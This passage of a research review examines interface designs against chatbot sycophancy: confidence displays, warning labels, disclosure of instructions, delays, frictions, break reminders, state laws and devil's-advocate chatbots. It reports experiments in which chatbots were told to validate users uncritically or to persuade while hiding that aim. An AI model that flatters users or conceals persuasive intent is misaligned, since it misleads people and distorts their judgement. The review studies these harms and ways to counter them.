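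Even a perfectly calibrated confidence figure could mislead. If a chatbot always agrees with its users, and they are right 70% of the time, it could accurately display 70% confidence. But a user who was already 70% sure and treated that figure as independent evidence would become about 84% sure.

One-sided selection is even harder to detect, because a score for each claim doesn't account for the claims the chatbot left out. In the number puzzle Batista and Griffiths used, an ideal confidence display could have marked every sequence as 100% correct while participants grew more confident in the wrong rule.

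A better design would estimate the model's confidence in an answer made without the user's opinion, then show how the figure changes when the model sees that opinion. A display such as "45% without your view, 90% with it" would show users that their opinion had affected the model's confidence, which they could act on much as they can when separate answers disagree. None of these studies tested such a display. The evidence from medical questions suggests that many users would need an explanation of the two numbers and a reason to look further.

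When a chatbot expresses doubt, users may also turn back to it for confirmation. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined 489,283 real exchanges and found that after uncertain wording, people were slightly more likely to ask the chatbot to support its answer than to dispute it. The records couldn't show whether anyone searched elsewhere. But users who ask a sycophantic chatbot "Are you sure?" only get another answer from the same conversation.

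### Percentages for personal advice

A probability can only be assigned to a claim that could turn out to be true or false. Botas and colleagues define confidence as the price a speaker would pay for a bet that returns a dollar if the claim is true. This definition works for "this medicine can cause drowsiness", but no event would settle a bet on "you were right to skip your sister's wedding".

A display could still put "80%" beside such a verdict. The number might be the share of repeated runs in which the chatbot sided with the user, a guess at how many people would agree, or the chance of something checkable, such as the sister getting in touch within a month. None of these is the chance that the user is morally right, but users could easily mistake the number for that if the display doesn't explain it.

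Consistency would be the easiest of these to calculate but probably the most misleading, because a model given the same one-sided account in every run could side with the user 20 times out of 20.

For advice of this kind, the interface would do better to leave out an overall score and attach percentages only to predictions or factual claims that someone could check. It could also list the facts the advice depends on, such as whether the sister knew about the work trip or had already offered to change the date. The user may be able to find these out, and the answers could change the advice.

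## Warning labels

A designer who can't calculate a meaningful percentage can still warn users that the chatbot tends to take their side. Many people apparently need the warning. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, a study of novices solving problems with chatbots, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) found that 71% of users did not notice the sycophantic traits. Labels are easy to add, and some lawmakers want to require them, especially to protect children. But a label can help only if people who know that a chatbot is sycophantic are less influenced by it.

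### An experiment with three labels

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested this directly. They recruited people online whose own experience closely matched one of four kinds of dispute, such as excluding somebody or getting involved in someone else's business. The 2,610 participants in the analysis each discussed their own conflict with a chatbot for eight turns. They instructed the chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o, to treat the user's actions as reasonable, justified and morally acceptable, and not to suggest any action, such as apologizing, unless the user asked about one.

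The chatbot was the same for everyone, and only the banner above the chat differed:

- One group saw no banner.
- The basic label read "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- The sycophancy label identified the chatbot as AI and added: "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."
- The impact label repeated the sycophancy label and added that this behavior harms people's relationships and well-being.

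The table compares each labeled group with the group that saw no banner. Each figure is Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings vary. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Basic label | Sycophancy label | Impact label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | Not significant | −0.18 | −0.16 |
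| Trust in its performance | Not significant | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Seeing it as objective | Not significant | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Willingness to use it again | Not significant | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Rated quality of its replies | Not significant | Not significant | −0.14 |
| Feeling understood and cared for | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| Feeling "in the right" | −0.05 (−0.15 to +0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to +0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to +0.02) |
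| Willingness to repair the relationship | +0.03 (−0.08 to +0.14) | +0.06 (−0.05 to +0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to +0.09) |

The basic label had no detectable effect on any measured outcome. The other two slightly reduced people's trust in the chatbot and their willingness to return to it. Even with the largest effect, −0.18, a randomly chosen person who saw no label would trust the chatbot more than a randomly chosen person who saw the label only about 55% of the time. Neither of these two labels significantly changed how right people felt they were or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

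### How much the labels could have helped

The paper's title overstates its results. Before the experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues set 0.15 as the smallest effect that would matter. They would conclude that a label had no meaningful benefit only if the confidence interval ruled out an improvement that large. For feeling in the right, the intervals include improvements of up to 0.19 with the sycophancy label and 0.20 with the impact label. For willingness to repair, the upper limits are 0.17 with the sycophancy label and 0.09 with the impact label. Only the last of these four results meets the standard for a negative result. The other three tests of the explicit labels are inconclusive.

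The experiment was also too small to detect weak effects reliably. If the impact label really did reduce people's sense of being right by 0.09, a study of this size would miss it roughly two times in three.

The claim that labels change what people think of a chatbot but not how much it influences them is better supported for willingness to repair than for feeling in the right. The impact label's estimated effect on willingness to repair was close to zero. The label lowered feeling in the right by 0.09, which was not statistically significant but was almost as large as the significant 0.11 drop in perceived objectivity.

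Every participant talked to a sycophantic chatbot, so the experiment can't show what share of sycophancy's effect a label removes. The earlier live-chat experiment by Cheng and colleagues allows a rough comparison. In that experiment, people felt 1.03 points more in the right, on a seven-point scale, after talking to an affirming chatbot than after talking to a disapproving one. If the standard deviation was about 1.5 points, which is an assumption, the impact label's estimated effect would be 0.14 points, or 13% of that gap, and the most favorable value in its interval would be 29%. The disapproving chatbot may have caused some of the gap, in which case the label's share of sycophancy's own effect would be larger.

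### Why people might distrust a chatbot and still follow it

Ibrahim and colleagues offer three possible explanations but tested none of them. The first is that a label changes people's considered opinion of the chatbot, while sycophancy works through the feeling of being understood and cared for. Their data fit this, since no label weakened that feeling. They also cite a study of flattery between people, *Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (Chan and Sengupta, 2010), which found that flattery affects people's behavior even when they recognize it as insincere.

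In the political experiments that Hedrih describes, by contrast, one-sided facts changed people's attitudes more than validation did. Both accounts could be right for different subjects. In a political discussion the chatbot can supply facts the user didn't know, but in a quarrel nearly all the facts come from the user, so feelings may matter more.

Ibrahim and colleagues' second explanation is that people don't apply a general warning to themselves. Psychologists have found that people readily accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them, a pattern known as the third-person effect. Someone could read the banner, agree that chatbots flatter people, and still think this chatbot is right about their sister.

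The third explanation is that a label may make people feel they understand how the system works, which can make them rely on it more. This has the least support in the experiment because the labeled groups, if anything, felt slightly less in the right. A false sense of understanding could still have partly canceled out a benefit from the label.

Another, simpler possibility is that a label gives people a reason to discount the chatbot's agreement but doesn't tell them what the chatbot left out. A user who discounted every word of a sycophantic reply would only return to the view they had before the conversation, which may already have been wrong. To feel less in the right than they did before the conversation, they would need to hear something new, such as how the other person saw the quarrel.

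### Teaching people about sycophancy

Warnings appear to have similar limits in politics. In *Inoculating Citizens Against Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026), which Ibrahim and colleagues cite, Marvel and Ju found that warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic chatbots cause in political discussions.

The title refers to inoculation, a technique from misinformation research that warns people about false information and refutes it in advance. *Inoculation discourages consumption of news from unreliable sources* (Chun, Durbin and colleagues, 2024) found that the technique made people less likely to choose unreliable sources but did not neutralize the misinformation itself. The chatbot labels may work similarly, since they made people less willing to return to the chatbot without clearly reducing the influence of the advice they had just received. That could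 still be useful if people asked a friend instead. But Ibrahim and colleagues measured only what participants said they were likely to do, after a single conversation.

Longer lessons haven't done much better. Puppart and Aru (2025) found that a short course in AI literacy, meaning knowledge of how AI works and where it fails, did not reduce over-reliance on wrong recommendations from ChatGPT. In the survival-ranking experiment by Koyuturk and colleagues, a video about sycophancy didn't detectably improve final rankings either, though with only 60 participants the experiment could have missed a modest improvement.

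Despite these results, warnings may still help with some kinds of tasks. In the experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson, a disclaimer helped people tell good advice from bad on logic questions, where they could check the reasoning themselves.

### Telling people what the chatbot is trying to do

A more specific disclosure worked much better against a chatbot designed to persuade. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults each discuss one of 60 policies with a chatbot. It was instructed to argue for a fixed position using facts and evidence, and to hide that it was trying to persuade. One group saw no disclosure, a second saw a prominent label identifying the content as AI-generated, and a third saw the same label along with the chatbot's actual instructions.

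| Disclosure | Average shift toward the chatbot's position (100-point scale) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label made no meaningful difference, and the experiment ruled out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Of the participants who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it, but they learned nothing from it because at least 98% of people in every group knew they had been talking to an AI. Among those who had seen no label, 29.5% falsely remembered one.

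Two earlier results seem to conflict, probably because only one study's AI label gave participants new information. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment on imagined disputes, participants trusted a reply less when its label attributed it to an AI than when the label attributed the same reply to a human. Ibrahim and colleagues added an AI label to an obvious chatbot, and trust did not change.

Showing participants the instructions roughly halved the persuasive effect. Those who saw them argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, but they didn't leave early, and they wrote slightly more messages than participants who saw no disclosure. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also found no evidence that the effect of this disclosure depended on participants' prior support for the policy. That is mildly encouraging for using disclosure against sycophancy, because a chatbot that argues for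 what a user already believes resembles a sycophantic one.

Disclosure may not work as well against sycophancy. Participants in the persuasion experiment knew exactly which position to be wary of, and it was often not their own. A sycophantic chatbot has no fixed position, and users have to argue against their own view to resist it. The disclosure also combined the chatbot's aim, its method and its instruction to hide both, so we can't tell from the experiment which part mattered.

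Still, the sycophancy label said only that the chatbot "may" agree, although the researchers had instructed it to take the user's side every time. A banner stating that instruction would be closer to the disclosure that worked, but nobody seems to have tried one. An ordinary chatbot would be harder to label this way because its sycophancy comes partly from training, so there may be no instruction to quote.

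### Reminders that a chatbot isn't human

Labels can also do harm. New York and California have passed laws requiring some chatbots to regularly remind users that they are not talking to a human. In a February 2026 opinion article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argued that such reminders may be useless or even dangerous for isolated people. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarizes their case.

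In several studies, people formed strong attachments to chatbots while knowing that they weren't human. Some people confide in a chatbot because they believe that, not being human, it won't judge or tease them, and confiding tends to deepen attachment. A reminder that a chatbot isn't human could therefore strengthen the dependence that lawmakers want to prevent.

Reminding users that a chatbot is not human could also cause distress. Interviewed by Higley (2026) in *Ask the expert*, Campos-Castillo describes a "bittersweet paradox" in which people draw comfort from a chatbot and are sad that their companion is artificial. A reminder may make loneliness worse for someone with nobody else to turn to. Campos-Castillo and Laestadius fear that, in the most extreme case, it could encourage suicidal thoughts in a person who wants to join the chatbot in its reality. They mention a young person who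 expressed that wish in a final message before dying by suicide.

The argument about confiding is weaker. If users already know that they are talking to a machine, they learn nothing from a reminder, and it isn't clear why they would confide more after reading it. The argument about distress is more persuasive, because a reminder of something a user already knows can still hurt at a bad moment. But both arguments rest on studies of how people relate to chatbots, and no one seems to have run an experiment on the reminders themselves or published a reply. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want research on how to word reminders and when to hold them back, not an end to all reminders, since a reminder may do less harm in an unemotional conversation than in one about loneliness.

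Leaving people undisturbed also has risks. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports a four-week experiment with more than 12,000 French adults, which suggests that chatbot conversations can leave people lonelier.

A sycophancy label could hurt lonely people in a similar way, since they would learn that the chatbot would have supported anyone. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, no label significantly reduced participants' sense of being understood and cared for. This is somewhat reassuring, but the participants were online research panel members having one short conversation, and many presumably had other people to talk to. Noshin and colleagues found that people on Reddit who were isolated or dealing with trauma often sought affirming replies for emotional support, so a label warning that the chatbot will agree with them may describe what they want from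 it.

### Why fact-check labels work better

Martel and Rand (2024), cited by Ibrahim and colleagues, found that fact-checkers' warning labels on false content reduce belief in it, even among people who distrust fact-checkers.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that sycophancy is harder to discount than misinformation because it concerns how users see themselves rather than the outside world. That seems plausible for quarrels, but it explains Marvel and Ju's result on political questions less easily.

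The two labels also differ in how much information they carry. A fact-check label appears on a particular claim that somebody has checked and found false, so a reader who trusts the label knows what to stop believing. A sycophancy banner appears above every reply, good or bad. It can make users more suspicious of the chatbot in general, but it can't help them identify which replies deserve suspicion.

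A sycophancy label would be more informative if it appeared only when an independent answer differed from the chatbot's reply. It would then give a specific finding about that reply, much as a fact-check does.

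## Forced pauses, delays and break reminders

Users can easily ignore a warning label, but an interface can also slow or interrupt them. A delay holds back an answer for some seconds so that the user can form a view first. An obstacle, such as an extra click or a minimum prompt length, makes an answer harder to request or read, so that people ask less often or think more for themselves. A break reminder appears after long use to encourage the user to stop for a while.

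Researchers have tested delays and obstacles, though not on sycophantic chatbots. Companies and lawmakers have mostly adopted break reminders, but no published trial seems to have tested whether the reminders change how long people use a chatbot or what they believe.

### Waiting for an answer

Buçinca and colleagues' 30-second wait was one of three devices that together reduced over-reliance. An earlier study, *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy* (Barber, Karahalios and colleagues, 2019), suggests how waiting might help. Participants did simple visual recognition tasks with advice from an algorithm. When the algorithm responded more slowly, they followed good algorithms more and bad ones somewhat less. Most of the devices in earlier sections had only one of these effects. In interviews, participants said they had often used the wait to think about and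 compare how they and the algorithm made their estimates.

Those participants could keep looking at the problem while they waited, but someone who has asked a chatbot for a slogan has less to do. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people in the United States three writing or advice tasks and a chatbot running on GPT-4o. Its replies began after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, depending on the group. The delay had no detectable effect on how many prompts people sent or how often they copied the chatbot's text.

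The length of the delay affected what participants thought of the replies. On a seven-point scale, they rated the chatbot's thoughtfulness at 5.76 with a 2-second delay, 6.09 with 9 seconds and 6.11 with 20 seconds, although the same model wrote all the replies. They also found it more useful with a 9-second delay than with a 2-second one. Their trust in its information did not differ significantly.

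Afterward, the 140 participants who had noticed a delay described how it affected them. Only five mentioned using the time productively, for example to reread the instructions or plan the next prompt, while 43 took the delay as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. Others may have used the time productively without mentioning it, and nothing on the screen encouraged participants to use it that way. Tan and colleagues suggest putting a short question in the pause, such as what the user expects the answer to include.

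If people read a delay as deliberation, delays may be a poor defense against sycophancy, because a chatbot that waits nine seconds before telling a user they were right may seem to have weighed the matter first. Barber and colleagues' result offers little reassurance either, because a user who forms an estimate during the wait will find that a sycophantic chatbot agrees with it.

Delays don't always improve people's opinion of a system. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic but not human* (2020) found that slow responses reduced people's trust in predictions made by algorithms but not in those made by humans. It attributes this to people's belief that prediction is easy for algorithms, so a longer wait doesn't suggest a better answer. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), delays reduced people's trust in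 a virtual agent and their willingness to keep using it. Users of current chatbots may be more forgiving of delays because some products offer a mode that reasons for longer and is more accurate. A delay could therefore make a flattering answer more persuasive in one product and less persuasive in another, whether or not the answer is right.

Tan and colleagues point out that an artificial delay can be deceptive, since users can't tell it from real computation. A notice explaining the delay would remove the deception and might stop people from mistaking the delay for deliberation, but the experiment didn't include one.

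### An extra click

In *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested a smaller obstacle and put it only where they thought users could do without the AI. They recruited 100 people to answer 60 multiple-choice questions on American foreign policy, elementary mathematics, computer science and biology. Participants could click a button to see which answer a language model would choose.

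All participants first took a quiz with five questions per topic. In the friction group, anyone who outscored the model on a topic had to click a second button to see its answers for that topic. A message next to the button asked whether they really wanted to see the prediction, and showed the model's average score and their own estimated score out of ten. Of the 53 people in this group, 49 had to make the extra click for mathematics, 42 for foreign policy, 12 for computer science and none for biology.

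The friction group looked at the model's answers significantly less often, and their accuracy did not change significantly. But they also looked less often in biology, where nobody had the extra click. Collins and colleagues call this a spillover effect and warn designers to expect such surprises. Spillover probably also occurred in computer science, where the group used the model less although about three-quarters of its members had no extra click.

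The message is a likely cause, because it told people that the model had done worse than they had on some topics, and they may have assumed the same about the others. People in the friction group expected the model to be less accurate on all four topics, and they tended to be more confident in themselves. In biology, where no participant had outscored the model on the quiz, this could easily lead to under-reliance.

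The quiz was also too short to identify experts reliably. A person who gets 60% of such questions right in the long run will get at least four out of five right about a third of the time, and would then seem better than a model that is right 70% of the time.

Collins and colleagues describe the drop in clicks as a reduction in over-reliance, but the drop doesn't show that people followed fewer wrong answers. Participants gave only a final answer, so the researchers couldn't tell who had needed help, and some people said they had clicked out of curiosity or to check an answer they already had. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the second click from that of the message.

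A message telling users that they know more than the AI would be a poor choice against sycophancy. A person whose chatbot has been confirming a mistake is already too sure of it, and the message could make them surer. Requiring an extra click without comparing the user to the AI would avoid this, though nobody knows how much of the effect would remain.

### Six obstacles in a writing task

Chen and Gero compared a wider range of obstacles. They asked 24 people to each write eight paragraphs of 50 to 80 words on subjects such as nuclear power and universal basic income. Each participant wrote one paragraph alone, one with an ordinary chatbot and one with each of six chatbots that had added friction. The chatbots ran on GPT-4o.

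After each paragraph, participants rated their workload and how strongly they felt that the writing was their own. They later tried to reproduce what they had written, after an interview and 50 arithmetic problems meant to clear their short-term memory. Chen and Gero scored this recall from 0 to 1. With the ordinary chatbot, ownership averaged 2.00 out of 5 and recall averaged 0.38. The table shows how much each alternative changed these scores.

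| Version | How it worked | Workload | Ownership | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing alone | No chatbot | +3.44 | +2.71 | +0.50 |
| Socratic questions | The chatbot asked questions and gave no answers | +5.59 | +2.25 | +0.40 |
| Long prompts | Prompts needed at least 20 words, and replies were about half as long as the prompt | +5.73 | +1.92 | +0.23 |
| Short replies | The chatbot wrote one sentence at a time | +4.56 | +1.38 | +0.21 |
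| Timed access | Moving a slider revealed the reply for 15 seconds | +5.65 | +1.21 | +0.29 |
| Draft first | The user wrote a tentative answer, and the chatbot commented on it and added to it | +2.13 | +1.04 | +0.07 |
| Held keys | The reply was visible only while the user held down four keys | +4.55 | +1.00 | +0.23 |

All six frictions significantly increased workload and ownership, and all except the draft-first version significantly improved recall. After using the ordinary chatbot, 63% of participants could pick out a sentence of their own from four options. Only the versions that gave short replies or asked Socratic questions significantly improved on that, and nearly everyone who used them succeeded. Both versions left users to put the paragraph together themselves.

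The frictions compare less favorably with writing alone. A paragraph took 3.15 minutes on average with the ordinary chatbot, about 4.5 minutes without any chatbot, and between about 5.2 and 6.6 minutes with the frictions. Writing alone also produced the highest average ownership and recall, and a lower average workload than every friction except draft-first. For a short paragraph that needs no research, someone who wants to think for themselves would do better to write without a chatbot than to use one with added friction. The frictions might compare better on longer tasks, or once people had got used to them.

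Some of the added effort had little to do with thinking. One participant said the two versions that hid the reply made them deal with a sudden loss of information when they wanted to develop their ideas. Others looked for ways around the rules. The long-prompt chatbot was supposed to reject padding, but besides the participant who typed strings of letters, another met the length rule by repeatedly pasting the chatbot's earlier text into new prompts.

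Hiding the replies discouraged some people from relying on them. Participants did not send more prompts with the held-keys and timed versions than with the ordinary chatbot. They often asked for shorter text they could take in before it disappeared, and one said that with the timed version they had just written the paragraph themselves. Chen and Gero caution that asking for less help isn't the same as thinking more deeply. Asking for less may be enough if the aim is only to break a habit of asking.

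Chen and Gero didn't measure sycophancy or over-reliance on wrong answers. The writing topics had no correct answers, and the study didn't test whether participants' opinions changed. How well these devices would work against an agreeable chatbot has to be inferred from their design, and several look unpromising.

The draft-first version has the same flaw as any commit-first design that gives the model the user's answer. It had users state a position and then built on it. It was also the easiest friction to use, and participants named it second most often when asked which friction had given them the greatest sense of ownership. The long-prompt rule has a milder form of the same flaw, because users who have to explain their context and intent will probably reveal more of their opinion.

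Hiding or shortening replies wouldn't prevent validation, since "you were right to leave" fits in one sentence and takes a second to read. A sycophantic chatbot limited to one sentence could even become more one-sided, because it might leave out the opposing considerations that seem to have produced much of the correction in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment.

Ownership, though good for a student writing an essay, may not be an advantage here either, because a person who has worked hard for a mistaken conclusion may be more reluctant to give it up. Socratic questions look more promising because they withhold the chatbot's agreement, at least if they challenge the user's premises.

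### Break reminders in products

Companies have little reason to add friction to every message, since people who find one chatbot slow can switch to another. A reminder that appears only in long sessions affects far fewer conversations. In December 2024, Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, announced a notification for hour-long sessions. In August 2025, OpenAI began asking users in long ChatGPT sessions whether it was a good time for a break, using a pop-up they can dismiss with one click. OpenAI has also tried optional friction with Study Mode, introduced in July 2025, which leads users through a problem step by step instead of simply giving the answer.

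Neither company appears to have published data on whether its reminders shorten sessions, end harmful conversations sooner or affect what users believe. The nearest evidence comes from research on phones and social media. Chen and Gero reviewed that research and report that interventions such as goal reminders, delayed access and redesigned feeds have reduced distraction and mindless scrolling, but have often annoyed people. A pop-up could plausibly shorten some chatbot sessions in the same way. But a user who thinks they are close to a great discovery probably doesn't want to stop, unlike someone scrolling out of habit, who often does.

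Even if a reminder gets the user to take a break, its effect would depend on what they do with the time, as with any pause. If they return to the same conversation, it still contains their opinions and the chatbot's praise, and the next reply will draw on both.

### Reminders required by law

California was the first state to require break reminders for some chatbot users, under *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), which covers companion chatbots. The bill defines these as AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service. A chatbot doesn't have to be sold as a companion to count, and Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect the definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots.

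The law took effect on January 1, 2026. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must by default display a clear notice at least every three hours of continuing interaction, reminding the user to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier draft would have required a recurring notice to all users that the chatbot is artificial. It would also have restricted features that encourage people to use a chatbot more.

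Three hours is a long time to wait for the first required reminder, given that eight turns were enough to make a difference in Cheng and colleagues' live-chat experiment. A teenager who sends one message a minute could send 180 in that time. The law also doesn't define "continuing", so someone who talks to a chatbot for two hours every evening might never see a reminder. It doesn't require break reminders for adults.

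The law won't produce much evidence about its reminders either. From July 2027, operators must report to the state each year on how often they refer users to crisis services and how they respond to suicidal thoughts. The report is limited to those subjects, so it can't include how many reminders users saw or whether they stopped chatting.

New York's companion law, which requires recurring reminders that a chatbot isn't human, is also in force. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, note that it has no extra duties for minors, unlike most of the other state laws they cover. Hawaii's law has taken effect too, and nine more states' laws will follow in 2027. All twelve require chatbots to disclose that they are AI. Some require this only at the start of a conversation, and others require repeated or constant notices during long ones. These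 disclosures are closer to warning labels than to break reminders, since they don't include a suggestion to stop.

California is replacing its break reminder. On September 10, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which repeals the three-hour rule and the other provisions specific to minors. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and most of its new duties begin on July 1. Operators will have to find out each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. Eichen and Leong report that operators who admit children will have to assess risks before releasing a chatbot, undergo independent audits, and turn off push notifications and lasting memory of past conversations by default. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the laws Newsom signed that day also include limits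 on chatbot sessions.

A session limit is stronger than a reminder because the user can't simply dismiss it. Turning off memory may do more to reduce sycophancy, since a chatbot that starts each conversation without the user's earlier opinions has fewer opinions to agree with. This is an inference, and the benefit would disappear as soon as the user repeated those opinions.

New York has gone further by restricting flattery itself, in a law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on October 28, 2026. The law limits twelve kinds of companion features for users under 18. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) lists among them simulated emotions, personal opinions, flattery and the use of things a child confided earlier. Operators will have to treat every user as a child until they establish that the user is an adult.

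## Prompts and chatbots that disagree

A designer can build in disagreement instead of limiting flattery. Unlike a pause, an objection can supply some of the considerations that an agreeable chatbot leaves out. A provocation is a short critique that the interface displays beside an AI's suggestion. A devil's advocate argues against whatever position a person or group holds, whether or not there is reason to think it wrong. A challenging chatbot questions the user throughout the conversation, as the Socratic version did in Chen and Gero's writing task.

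Experiments have directly compared chatbots that challenge users with chatbots that agree with them. The evidence on provocations and devil's advocates comes from tasks in which the AI did not echo the user.

### Critiques beside an AI's suggestions

*It makes you think* (Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) tested provocations with 24 people who drew up shortlists with an AI's help. Half chose charities for local grants, and half chose bad films for a family movie night. The AI proposed criteria for each list, which participants could edit, apply or ignore. Twelve participants also saw a yellow box beside each criterion with a critique of up to two sentences, such as a warning that a larger grant might not have a greater impact.

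Participants thought aloud as they worked, and their comments showed that the critiques changed some decisions. One person who had considered a film's box-office performance important was confused by the critique of that criterion and gave it less weight. But most of the measured differences were not statistically significant. The shortlists were somewhat more varied with provocations, while the number of interface actions was almost the same (155 with them and 152 without).

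On one question, whether they had considered that the AI's suggestion could be wrong, participants who saw critiques scored significantly lower than those who didn't, averaging 3.08 out of 5 compared with 4.08. This is the opposite of the intended effect. Drosos and colleagues suspect that participants relied too much on the critiques. Perhaps people assumed that the interface had already pointed out whatever was wrong. The result may also be due to chance, since the study compared at least 30 questionnaire items. With 12 people in each group, the study was less than 50% likely to detect even a large effect.

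Some participants also compared the critiques to cookie notices and other text they routinely ignore. One was more likely to skip a critique that gave them nothing to do.

A provocation criticizes the AI's suggestion, not the user's opinion. A sycophantic chatbot's suggestion often repeats the user's opinion, so a designer could challenge that opinion by criticizing the suggestion. People may find this easier to accept than being told they are wrong.

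### Devil's advocates

An experiment on group decisions offers some support for directing objections at the AI's output. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) asked 350 people in 120 small groups to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Participants made their own predictions, saw an AI model's prediction, and then discussed the case by text. The researchers had trained the model without data on Black defendants with relatively few earlier offenses. The model was right in 37.5% of cases involving such defendants and 62.5% of the others.

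Some groups had no devil's advocate. In the rest, a chatbot running on GPT-3.5 argued against either the AI's prediction or the group's initial majority. It either posted three criticisms at the start or replied to people throughout the discussion.

Only the chatbot that argued against the AI throughout significantly improved accuracy. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, or at most about seven percentage points, and barely reached significance (*p* = 0.047) in a study that tested four versions. No version significantly reduced how often groups followed the AI when it was wrong. Arguing against the majority, which is closer to contradicting a user's own opinion, had no significant effect on accuracy.

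The groups with the most accurate version also rated their own performance lowest. They found their teammates' contributions less useful, rating them 3.82 out of 5, versus 4.41 in groups without a devil's advocate. Chiang and colleagues suspect that constant argument caused some discomfort. The chatbot sometimes repeated the same objection until people ignored it, which newer models would probably do less. In another study of groups, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), one participant thought a devil's advocate wasn't worth the energy if the decision came out the same.

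Human devil's advocates may worry that the group will stop accepting them, and using a chatbot solves that problem. But earlier research found that dissent is most persuasive when it comes from someone who believes it, and a chatbot that objects because it was told to has the same weakness as a person playing a role.

*Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (Han and Martelaro, 2026) tested AI objections on a task with no right answer. The study asked 45 design students to improve a city website where residents report problems such as potholes. After a first draft, one group reviewed their work alone. Another followed written guidance on thinking through conflicts between the people affected. The third received two rounds of objections that an AI agent wrote from those people's viewpoints. All three groups then revised their drafts.

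| Average per participant | Reviewed alone | Written guidance | AI objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas edited | 0.53 | 1.60 | 1.93 |
| Ideas added | 2.13 | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Reconsidered what makes a design effective (1–7) | 4.00 | 5.47 | 5.47 |
| Changed their design thinking (1–7) | 3.60 | 4.13 | 5.33 |

Both the guidance and the AI significantly increased editing and reconsideration, and their effects on editing did not differ significantly. Much of the benefit may therefore come from imagining who would object, with or without an AI. The AI had the advantage of raising specific objections. When it pointed out that older residents might not use smartphones or computers, one student changed a chatbot that would answer every question into one that referred people to the city's call center. But none of the groups reported a major change of direction, and the number of edits doesn't show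 whether the designs improved.

Participants who received AI objections could mark parts of their design as closed to further criticism, and 11 of the 15 did so to protect existing ideas. A user attached to a mistaken belief would probably do the same. One participant found the criticism of every aspect of their design discouraging. Several others felt more confident because their ideas had been "tested", but surviving an objection is a good reason for confidence only if the objection had a fair chance of exposing a flaw. Han and Martelaro also warn against treating synthetic objections as a substitute for real people's views.

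### What an objection reveals

In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), the devil's advocate chatbot is instructed to identify the applicant a group prefers and argue for a rival. A chatbot that follows these instructions will object to a good choice as readily as to a bad one, so its objection is not evidence of a mistake.

Bayes' rule makes this precise. The odds that a user is right, after hearing an objection, are:

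odds before × *P*(objection | user is right) / *P*(objection | user is wrong)

If the chatbot always objects, both probabilities are 1 and the odds stay the same, so its objection is uninformative. The same is true of agreement from a chatbot that always agrees.

In the earlier example, a user who is normally right 70% of the time is right only 37% of the time when an independent adviser disagrees. When a devil's advocate disagrees, the user is still right 70% of the time. Mistaking a devil's advocate for an independent adviser will therefore cause an unwarranted loss of confidence, just as mistaking a sycophantic chatbot for an independent adviser will cause an unwarranted gain. Telling users that the chatbot always objects would prevent the mistake but also give them a reason to ignore the chatbot.

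The user therefore has to judge the objection by its content. Suppose the user has a 70% chance of being right, checks each objection, and finds a serious problem in 60% of the cases where they are wrong and 15% of those where they are right. Finding a serious problem then lowers the chance that they are right to 37%, and finding none raises it to 83%. However, language models can write a plausible objection to almost anything. If the objections seem serious in half of the cases where the user is right, instead of 15%, a serious-looking objection lowers the chance only to 66%.

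An objection needs to contain something the user can check, and making it more forceful doesn't help. This fits the third experiment in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, in which disagreeable chatbots left people with less extreme attitudes than sycophantic chatbots did, but only when the chatbots supplied facts.

A rule of always objecting affects users differently depending on whether they are already right. Someone may correctly believe that antibiotics won't cure their cold. A chatbot that has to argue the other side might describe bacterial infections that can follow a cold and feel much like one. Everything it writes could be true, and the user could still end up asking a doctor for pills they don't need. This is the same one-sided selection of facts that makes sycophancy harmful, except that it pushes people away from their opinion. If users are right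 70% of the time, 70% of the chatbot's objections will be to correct beliefs.

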